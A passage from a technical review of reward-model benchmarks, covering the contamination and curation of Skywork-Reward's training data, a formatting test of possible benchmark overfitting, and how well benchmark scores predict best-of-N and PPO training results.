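Both models put brown last, so they score the same on ordinary accuracy. Only model A meets the second requirement. With model B, a policy in training would gain 3.8 points by switching from violet to red but only 0.3 by switching from brown to violet, so it would learn to answer red much faster than it learned to avoid wrong answers.

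#### Results by domain

| Model | Average | Math | Instructions | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (72B) | 82.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 61.3 | 71.6 | 40.0 | 58.2 | 79.4 | 84.4 | 34.0 |

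LMUnit is a generative reward model that checks an answer against a list of criteria, like unit tests for code. It did best on Ties, perhaps because two correct colours meet the same criteria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the best at mathematics but the worst of the three large or leading models on Focus. The 0.6B Skywork model scored within 6 points of the 8B Skywork model on mathematics but 47 points below it on Ties.

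### Eight models on seven tests

Liu and colleagues compared dozens of models on all these tests, counting the two parts of PPE separately. The figures below are accuracies. QRM-Gemma-2-27B uses Dorka's method of predicting a spread of ratings, and INF-ORM is a 70B scoring model based on Llama 3.1.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | RMB |
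|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.8 | 45.5 | 67.1 | 63.8 | 57.5 | 62.8 | 72.0 |
| FsfairX | 84.7 | 62.9 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 63.1 | 70.2 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 65.9 | 57.5 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 93.9 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| INF-ORM | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 70.5 |
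| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 67.1 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 |

ArmoRM's row is less favorable than the results in its own paper. ArmoRM shares a backbone with FsfairX, so comparing the two shows what the nineteen ratings and the gating network added. They added 5.7 points on RewardBench and 3.6 on RewardBench 2. On the other five tests, ArmoRM scored lower than FsfairX, by between 0.2 points on JudgeBench and 5.6 on RMB. Averaged over all seven tests, the two are nearly level, at 67.4 and 67.5.

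QRM-Gemma-2-27B is a more extreme case, scoring 94.4 on RewardBench but agreeing with Arena voters only 52.3% of the time, barely above chance. Starling-RM-34B had the lowest RewardBench score of the eight but came third on RMB, where the GPT-4 labels probably help it.

Comparisons between papers need more caution. The RM-Bench paper gives InternLM2-20B-Reward a Hard score of 50.7, while Liu and colleagues give the same model 62.8. The two papers report the same score for NVIDIA's 340B model, so they may have run the InternLM model differently.

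### Why the tests disagree

Across the 24 earlier open models in Liu and colleagues' full table, RewardBench and RMB scores have a correlation of about 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Leaving out QRM-Gemma-2-27B, an outlier, raises the correlation only to 0.19. RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which both reward verified correctness and on-topic answers, have a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is 0.80 between PPE Preference and RMB, which both reward agreement with a rater's overall preference.

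Malik and colleagues found much higher correlations, between 0.89 and 0.98, for RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. They tested 17 models of their own, three of which were very poor. The worst scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, far below chance. All the tests separate broken reward models from working ones, so a few broken models are enough to produce a high correlation. Without those three, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference falls from 0.89 to about 0.46. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer choosing between several decent models.

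The same paper shows that training data can improve one ability at the expense of another. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8B backbone on two datasets. The best model trained on Skywork's pairs scored 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality, while the best one trained on Tulu's pairs scored 71.3 on Focus and 74.3 on Factuality. Which model looks better depends on how many questions of each kind a benchmark contains.

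Developers may also have tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their two benchmarks were less correlated for other groups' models than for their own, and suggest such tuning as a possible reason. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of RewardBench's top 20 models shared a backbone or had very similar training data. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other tests often stayed the same or fell.

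### Being correct and being preferred

RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench 2, PPE Correctness and the four main categories of RewardBench all test for correctness, or at least for a predefined difference between answers. If the labels are right, every miss is a real error and a perfect score is possible. These tests can show whether a reward model recognizes bugs, false statements or off-topic answers, but not much about how it handles the many cases in which both answers are acceptable and one is clearer, kinder or more useful.

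PPE Preference and RMB cover those cases by testing agreement with raters, but when a reward model disagrees with the raters, either could be wrong. A voter who can't check a proof may prefer a wrong one that sounds confident, and a reward model that picks the correct proof then loses a point. A high score on PPE Preference shows that a model predicts the choices of Chatbot Arena's users, and a high score on RMB shows that it predicts GPT-4's ratings, but neither shows that the preferred answers are true.

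### Current leaders, and which tests are saturated

In 2025, an experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was also trained on pairs with their labels reversed, led the open scoring models on all seven tests. It scored 97.8 on RewardBench, 86.5 on RewardBench 2, 79.8 on PPE Preference, 87.2 on PPE Correctness, 89.3 on RMB, 96.0 on RM-Bench and 83.4 on JudgeBench. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet still described the Skywork series as the state of the art for resisting stylistic bias. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, an undated page that collects benchmark results, still lists the experimental model first on RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE Preference. Its best JudgeBench score is 93.3, from a system called OpenRS, and its best RewardBench 2 score is 92.1. The page is incomplete, since its top score for precise instructions is 57.5 and Liu and colleagues had already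 reported 67.8.

RewardBench is saturated. Ai2 has frozen the leaderboard, which also carries a warning that many of the top models were trained on contaminated data. RM-Bench has little room left for improvement, with a top score of 96.0, although most models failed its Hard condition in 2024. A Stanford University database of test results lists the newer benchmark by Malik and colleagues as not saturated. Models have the most room to improve on its precise instructions, where even the experimental Skywork model picked the wrong answer about a third of the time.

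## Skywork-Reward: 26 million curated pairs, and doubts about its scores

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, makes the reward models that lead most of these tests. Their design is ordinary, with a backbone, a reward head with one output and the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Skywork put its effort into selecting and relabelling preference pairs that other groups had published, about 80,000 for the first version in 2024 and 26 million for the second in 2025. Soon after Skywork released the first dataset, an outsider found that part of it overlapped with RewardBench. Skywork has not released the second dataset, so outsiders can't check the newer models for the same overlap.

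### The first version and its 80,000 pairs

*Skywork-Reward* describes how the team started with seven public datasets, about 378,000 pairs in total, and kept roughly 82,000 of them.

| Source | Pairs kept | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |

Magpie produces prompts without human writers. A developer gives a chat model an empty conversation template, and the model fills in a question that a user might have typed. In the Magpie datasets, a model then wrote five answers to each question, and the answers that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest formed the pair. Nearly three quarters of the first Skywork dataset was therefore labelled by ArmoRM, which was itself trained largely on AI ratings.

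Magpie pairs made up 93% of the starting pool, so the team cut them the most. It ranked the pairs by the average ArmoRM score of their two answers, then kept the top 30% in mathematics, the top 30% in coding and the top 10% of everything else. This ranking compares scores across prompts, and ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8B Llama model above those from 70B models. To correct for this, the team subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the 8B model's answers and 0.05 from those of the older 70B model, which put the datasets in the order it wanted.

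The team used pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, only if they had adversarial prompts and an earlier version of its reward model already ranked them correctly. Training on all the adversarial pairs had reduced general accuracy more than it improved safety.

Filtering the pairs raised the RewardBench score, but the choice of datasets mattered more. With Llama-3.1-8B as the backbone, training on Preference 700K, an older public collection, gave a score of 86.9. The 378,000 unfiltered pairs gave 91.8, and the final selection gave 92.5. With the 27B Gemma 2 backbone, the corresponding scores were 88.1, 92.6 and 93.8.

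The team also tried seven alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss on the Gemma model, and none beat it. Six scored between 92.3 and 93.7, too close to separate reliably. The seventh, a cross-entropy loss, scored 87.6. It pushes the score of every chosen answer above zero and of every rejected answer below zero. This requires a common score level across prompts, which preference pairs don't provide.

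### The overlap with RewardBench

While the team was writing its October 2024 paper, it learned that the dataset shared prompts with RewardBench. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert published the matches and the script that found them. The script looks for runs of at least seven consecutive words that occur in both sets of prompts. It found 673 matches, 530 of them in RewardBench's mathematics and coding subsets. Some matches were whole prompts, including one that sets up a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

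Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts. A model that has memorized a prompt may reproduce it when generating new ones, so a synthetic dataset can contain benchmark questions even if no one copied them in.

Version 0.1 of the Skywork dataset had 5,402 prompts that matched RewardBench prompts, and the cleaned version 0.2 had 445. But those 445 still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, so the cleaning reduced the number of matching training prompts far more than the number of test prompts they matched. The script also flagged 2,394 prompts in Nectar and 15,349 in Preference 700K, the dataset used to train FsfairX, from which ArmoRM takes its backbone.

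When the team removed the flagged pairs and retrained, the 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every remaining match as well gave nearly identical results. The team also used a validation set to decide when to stop the second round of training, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing the pairs. Still, it is good evidence that this overlap did not inflate the scores much. The matches were between prompts, and a reward model gains little from having seen a test question with different answers.

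Further filtering with several language models cut the data to 66,000 pairs and raised the 27B model's score to 96.3. Adding 20,000 carefully selected Magpie pairs raised it to 96.8. The team held these models back, partly because it couldn't tell whether they gave better reward signals or had merely overfitted to RewardBench.

### Building the 2025 dataset: human and AI labels

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing pairs, named SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The team had first tried generating new answers, but didn't have the resources to do so at this scale. They therefore worked in two stages to decide which of the existing labels to trust.

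Stage 1 covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models first described each pair with five attributes: the type of task, how objective the preference is, how controversial it is, what a good answer needs, and a short guideline for judging that pair.

Human annotators then checked a portion of the pairs, which became the "gold" set. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult chat models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any that an annotator couldn't judge.

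The gold set served mainly as a test. AI raters labelled a larger "silver" set, and in each round a reward model was trained on the silver labels and its accuracy measured on the gold ones. The first round used version 0.2 of the older Skywork dataset as its seed.

The next step looked for more data where the reward model was weak. For each gold pair, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the human choice. The team then retrieved $k$ similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

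$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Probability given to the human choice | Similar pairs retrieved |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1 |

The method thus adds eight new pairs for each gold pair the model gets wrong and at most four for each one it gets right. Similarity depends on the prompt and the five attributes, not on the wording of the two answers.

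AI raters labelled the retrieved pairs. Before judging a pair, each rater saw up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels, so that it could follow the annotators' decisions. Several models judged each pair, with the answers in random order. The team first combined each model's repeated judgements, then the results across models.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. That comes to about 80,000 to 120,000 human labels for at most about $80,000. Some of the paper's authors also annotated without pay.

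### Filtering tens of millions of pairs

Stage 2 used no new human labels. The best reward model from Stage 1 scored each remaining pair. Pairs whose scores matched the existing label stayed in the dataset without further checking. The AI raters judged the rest, again with similar gold pairs as examples.

The team also trained a separate "gold" reward model only on human-verified pairs. A second filter kept a pair only if its original label matched the preference of this model and that of either the AI raters or the best Stage 1 model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without needing attributes or new labels.

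The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. The team also trained an experimental 8B model, whose name ends in "40M", on both sets, after swapping the chosen and rejected labels in the discarded pairs.

Reversing a label is risky, because a pair may fail the filters when its two answers are equally good. Liu and colleagues had people judge a random sample, and these judges agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When the first-version Skywork 8B model was the filter, agreement was only 69% for kept labels and 57% for reversed ones. Liu and colleagues don't give the sample size, and they warn that the reversed data may still contain noisy or unrepresentative preferences.

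### What the curation added

More data brought almost no improvement without curation. In tests on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the seed model. Reward models trained on single public datasets averaged at most 69.4 over seven benchmarks, and one trained on all of those datasets together averaged 68.9.

The team then compared ways of curating the data in the first round. AI labelling alone raised the average score by 0.1 points over the seed model, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI raters similar human-labelled pairs gave 0.9 points more than AI labelling without them.

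A further experiment compared three ways of working for the annotators:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the five AI-written attributes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, chat models and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and models trained on those subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be noise, but the gain from the full protocol is much too large to be noise.

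These results show that people with AI tools labeled better than AI raters alone, but not that people label better than AI in general. Without AI tools, annotators agreed with the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. AI raters agreed on 75% and 63% alone, and on 93% and 84% when given human examples. The last two figures may be inflated because the examples came from the same gold set as the test.

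The advantage of human guidance grew over the eight rounds. The revised version of the paper tracks the average score of models trained on the data accumulated so far:

| Data | Seed | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
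| The same, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding reversed pairs raised the score by 4 points with human guidance but by only 0.3 without it. This would make sense if reversal helps only when the filter can separate wrong labels from pairs where the two responses are nearly equal in quality.

All of these comparisons rely on public benchmarks. If the pool contained any benchmark material and the curation tended to keep it, that could also make curation look effective in these experiments.

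### A record average, and an unusually good backbone

The experimental 40M model averaged 88.6 over the seven benchmarks, and the version trained without the reversed pairs averaged 85.8. The best earlier open model, the 70B INF-ORM, averaged 73.8. An 8B model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early version of the dataset, beat INF-ORM on the six benchmarks available at the time.

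The AI raters that labelled the data, combined into one judge, averaged 86.0. The combined judge beat the 40M model on the two correctness tests, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, and did worse on the other five. A trained model can outperform the AI raters that labelled its data if human guidance corrects their mistakes, but contamination could produce the same pattern.

The backbone made a surprisingly large difference:

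| Backbone, all trained on the curated data | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen3-8B by 6.5 points on average and by 10.2 on RM-Bench, although Qwen3 is the newer model. The advantage did not extend to every Llama model, since the 3B one scored about the same as Qwen3-4B. Doubling the Qwen backbone from 4B to 8B added only 1.5 points, while going from the 3B to the 8B Llama added 8.7.

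One possible explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B had already seen some of the benchmark prompts, as Lambert suspected of the 405B version. But Llama 3.1 models also generated much of the first Skywork dataset, and a backbone may be better at judging text from its own model family. Gemma's high score suggests that Llama isn't unique.

### The JudgeBench formatting test

The strongest public challenge to these scores came within weeks of the release, in Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). Wang found it suspicious that one model led every benchmark by a wide margin when the benchmarks barely correlate with one another. The JudgeBench result looked especially odd, because its problems are supposed to need reasoning and the 40M model writes nothing before scoring. The Skywork paper averages the four JudgeBench subjects equally, which puts the 40M model slightly behind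 o3-mini at its highest effort setting. Under the official method, which counts every pair equally, Wang measured 82% for the 40M model and 80.9% for o3-mini, a reasoning model that may write thousands of tokens.

Wang looked for a way to test for overfitting without access to the training data. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge items are multiple-choice questions with an added instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This formatting doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the answers, which still gave the chosen letter once. A reward model that judges the content should score about the same after these changes.

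| Skywork model | Original | Edited | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First version, 8B, original data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First version, 8B, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

With 154 items, each accuracy has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The 40M model lost a net 21 items, which is hard to explain by chance. The other models lost seven to nine each, so any one of those drops could be noise. It is less certain that the 40M model really lost more than its closest sibling. Their drops differ by 9 points, or 14 items, but the error on that difference can't be calculated without the item-by-item results, which Wang didn't publish.

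If the larger drop is real, the 40M model relied on the formatting more than the related models did. It could have learned this from JudgeBench items in its training data or from unrelated multiple-choice questions that used the same instruction. Deleting the five letters can also change the end of the answer, where the reward head reads the model's state. That might explain why every model's score fell a little, but not why the 40M model's fell so much. Wang acknowledges that the test is imperfect and describes gaming of the benchmark as possible but not definite.

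Most of the improvement between the two generations also remains on the edited items. The 40M model still beats the first-version model trained on cleaned data by 13 points, and the V2 model without reversed pairs beats that first-version model by 16. However, the 40M model loses its lead over the V2 model without reversed pairs.

Wang's post on backbones overstates the gaps between Llama and Qwen models trained on "the exact same preference data", giving them as 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench. It compares Qwen3-8B with the 40M model, which was also trained on the reversed pairs. With the same data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points.

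Wang also has a stake in the outcome as lead author of the competing HelpSteer datasets. The 70B Nemotron model from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues averaged 71.6 in Skywork's comparison, 17 points below the 40M model. This stake doesn't make the measurements wrong, and they are easy to repeat because the reward models and JudgeBench are public.

### The team's later evidence

Wang also complained that the original paper never used the reward models to train a policy. For the revised version, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on example answers, then trained them by reinforcement learning with different reward models. The figures are averages over MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard, all of which use AI judges to grade chat answers.

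| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| With the first-version Skywork 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| With the first-version Skywork 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| With V2, Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| With V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The developer's own chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

Training with the V2 models clearly worked better than training with the older Skywork models, including one several times their size. The training prompts came from the team's own preference data pool, so the experiment doesn't show how well the reward models work on unfamiliar prompts.

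The team also compared reward models with human judgements on an internal set of held-out pairs. The Llama-based V2 model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, ahead of the Qwen3-4B version at 75.6%, GPT-4o at 74.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 72.1%. If the judges followed the same annotation protocol as the gold labels, the comparison favours a model trained on that protocol. The paper doesn't report how many pairs or judges were used.

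Both experiments support the V2 series, but neither includes the 40M model.

To prevent contamination, the team originally removed every training pair whose opening prompt shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. Wang objected that such a filter can miss paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with shuffled options. The revised paper adds a stricter check, which looks for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts. A large Qwen model then reviewed the matches and classified none of the new ones as real contamination. The stricter check would probably catch questions with shuffled options, because the question itself would still match, but it could miss a thorough paraphrase.

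The original filter is also relevant to the formatting test, because it should have flagged any training prompt containing the five-letter instruction, which is longer than 13 words. If no such prompt got through, the 40M model must have learned the format elsewhere, perhaps from later turns in a conversation, which the first filter didn't check. But the team reports that about 23% of flagged samples were false alarms, mostly common phrases, and that it put these back. A stock formatting instruction looks much like a common phrase, so prompts containing it may have been restored too. Someone with the dataset could check by searching for the instruction.

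### Unreleased data

Nobody outside Skywork can run that search. In July 2025 Wang reported that the team had no plans to release SynPref-40M. In spring 2026 Liu and colleagues' code page still listed eight models and no dataset, and readers' requests for the data on the paper's Hugging Face page had no visible reply. Copyright doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the revised paper states that the sources' licences permit redistribution. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, a version of the paper without the Skywork name, appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, so publication there did not require releasing the data.

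The written description is not a full substitute. The revised paper lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B among its AI raters, but that model came out in August 2025, a month after the reward models. The reward models' scores are still the same as those Wang quoted in July. At least some of the labelling the paper describes must therefore have happened after the released models were trained, and readers can't tell how much.

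The description does help answer Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's question of whether the V2 models were trained on HelpSteer2. The models probably were, because the seed dataset contained more than 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs.

Wang compares the situation to George Akerlof's 1970 "market for lemons", in which good used cars disappear from the market because buyers can't tell them from bad ones. A developer who publishes training data risks having someone find benchmark items in it, as happened to Skywork in 2024, while one who keeps the data private avoids that risk and can still top the leaderboard. If leaderboards treat both alike, developers have a reason to stop publishing data.

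Wang suggests labeling each model on leaderboards by how much its developer has released, and keeping some benchmarks' questions secret, though outsiders can't check secret questions for wrong labels. A third proposal is to train the same standard policy with each reward model and compare the results, which would be harder to game but expensive.

Newer benchmarks offer some protection. The Llama-based V2 model without reversed pairs did well on RewardBench 2, released only a month before the model, and the Qwen3-8B version did well on RMGAP, released after it. Both models were trained only on the 26 million curated pairs. Liu and colleagues recommend the Llama-based one for most uses and the 40M model only for research.

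## Whether a benchmark score predicts results in use

Training a language model with every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually choose by benchmark score. That makes sense only if higher-scoring reward models also give better results in use. Malik and colleagues tested this in two experiments for RewardBench 2, their benchmark of mostly unpublished questions. A reward model's score was a good guide to how well it would pick the best of several answers, but a poor guide to how good a language model trained with it would be.

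### Picking the best of 16 answers

The first experiment used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model that Ai2 made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on example answers ("SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning). The model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven tests, which cover school and competition mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, following exact instructions and open-ended chat. For each question, the team graded the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' average grades had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

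Factuality scores predicted the average grade better than scores in the benchmark's other five domains. Math scores predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, which is unsurprising because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

Including very poor models raises this figure, as it does the correlations between benchmarks. For the 14 decent reward models in the team's second experiment, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.66.

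How well the benchmark predicts results also depends on which model wrote the answers. The team also tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and the finished version of Tulu 3, but these got so many answers right that the reward models' choices made less difference. Results on the different tests then stopped correlating even with one another. The benchmark is therefore likely to be less predictive on tasks that a developer's policy already does well.

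Two specialized benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results. *ToolRM* (2025) tested 11 reward models on answers that call software tools. Scores on its benchmark correlated with best-of-32 results at 0.84 on average, ranging from 0.62 to 0.94 across the six models that wrote the answers. In counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.70 between scores on its own benchmark and best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. It judged the selected replies by how closely they matched a reference counsellor's reply, which is a crude measure of good counselling.

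### Training the same policy with 17 reward models

In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of their own reward models, one at a time. They averaged each trained policy's results over nine tests. Before PPO, Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 had trained from the same SFT model with DPO, scored 60.3.

| Reward model's backbone | Its preference pairs | Models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
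|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu's, or Tulu's and Skywork's | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu's, with labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork's only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu's, or Tulu's and Skywork's | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

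The nine reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies they trained differ by only 1.2. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6. The benchmark did identify the bad reward models in the second row, one of which lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Above about 50, a higher benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy, and PPO did about as well as DPO.

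The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and picked the best answers in the best-of-16 test, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. PPO with the highest scorer, at 72.9, raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, to 54.5. The policy trained with a deliberately spoiled Tulu reward model, which scored 42.0 on the benchmark, reached 56.4.

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three spoiled ones. The negative correlation comes mostly from the five models in the last two rows, which happen to score high, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Still, the reversal shows that the positive correlation would be little help to someone choosing between decent reward models.

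The Llama-based reward models also scored higher than the nine Tulu-based ones on the original RewardBench (88.6 to 89.3, against 76.2 to 85.9) and on RM-Bench, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

### What the mismatched models have in common

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to two kinds of mismatch. The Llama-based reward models come from a different chain of training than the policy. The reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs had learned from different prompts than the ones used in PPO, which came from Tulu's preference data.

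Comparisons between the reward models give a rough size for each effect. With Tulu's pairs alone, PPO results averaged 60.1 with the matched reward models and 56.4 with the Llama-based one, a difference of 3.7 points. With both sets of pairs, the difference was 4.9 points. Keeping the Tulu backbone but replacing Tulu's pairs with Skywork's lowered the average by 2.3 points. The team advises copying a high-scoring model's recipe instead of using the model itself.

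"Lineage" is a narrow distinction here, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 were both trained from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The team used only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the policy, because PPO is complicated to run with two different tokenizers. This ruled out backbones from unrelated families such as Qwen.

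One of several possible causes of the lineage effect is that reward models slightly prefer text from their own backbone's family, a preference the team measured on 977 prompts. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward a Tulu policy for sounding more like Llama instead of for answering better. But it is not obvious why that would hurt results on tests of skill.

The scale of the scores could also explain the gap. Doubling the spread of a reward model's scores has the same effect on PPO as halving the penalty $\beta$ that keeps the policy near its starting point. The team reran the mismatched models with $\beta$ at 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. This makes scale a less likely explanation, but the team tested only a modest change in $\beta$.

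Llama-based reward models were the best judges of this policy's answers in the best-of-16 results, which rules out the simplest explanation, that they can't judge Tulu's answers. Either their judgments get worse once training has changed the answers (overoptimization), or they rank the answers correctly but the gaps between their scores make poor training signals.

The Skywork-only models differ from the others in more than the prompts they were trained on. Tulu's preference data also includes answers written by the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, so the matched reward models had already seen the policy's answers as well as the prompts. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

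The Llama-based reward models may have done badly because their lineage differs from the policy's, or because they are poor for PPO. The existing results can't separate these explanations, since they cover only one policy, one algorithm and one backbone that differs from the policy's. The most useful missing test would use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy. Lineage would be a convincing explanation if the Llama-based reward models trained it best, while another bad result would mean they are poor for PPO.

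Skywork's later training experiment is evidence against a general rule that reward models work best with policies from the same model family. The Llama-based V2 reward model beat the Qwen-based one by 2.7 points with a Llama policy and by 2.1 points with a Qwen policy, so matching the families made little difference.

### Accuracy when the backbones match

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the policy and all the reward models to avoid any mismatch of backbone. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the "gold" standard, in place of human judgement, and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

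For each one, they measured how much of the possible gain the imperfect reward model delivered:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained with the imperfect model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained with the gold model. If training with the gold model raises the average from 2 to 6 and training with the imperfect model raises it from 2 to 5, training with the imperfect model achieves 75% of the possible gain.

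Accuracy on RewardBench prompts had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share in best-of-N sampling and 0.61 in PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though 0.75 seems too high for that description. Their better evidence is that reward models with nearly the same accuracy often led to quite different gains. With PPO, the most accurate reward model typically produced about the second-best policy.

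Accuracy on one kind of task also predicted results less well with PPO than with best-of-N sampling. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. The paper suggests that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO because they all change the same policy. Best-of-N sampling handles each prompt separately.

Scores on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one best predicted best-of-N results. For PPO, scores on pairs of an excellent answer and a middling one were better predictors, presumably because the policy soon stops writing poor answers. The team ran PPO without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so these policies probably changed more than they would in ordinary use.

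### Why a reward model must also spread its scores

Pairwise accuracy measures only whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. Best-of-N sampling needs only this ranking, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to generate.

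The core of the argument is short in the simplest case, in which the policy has one adjustable number for each possible answer and there is no penalty for moving away from the start. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's current average score. Each training step changes the number for $y$ in proportion to

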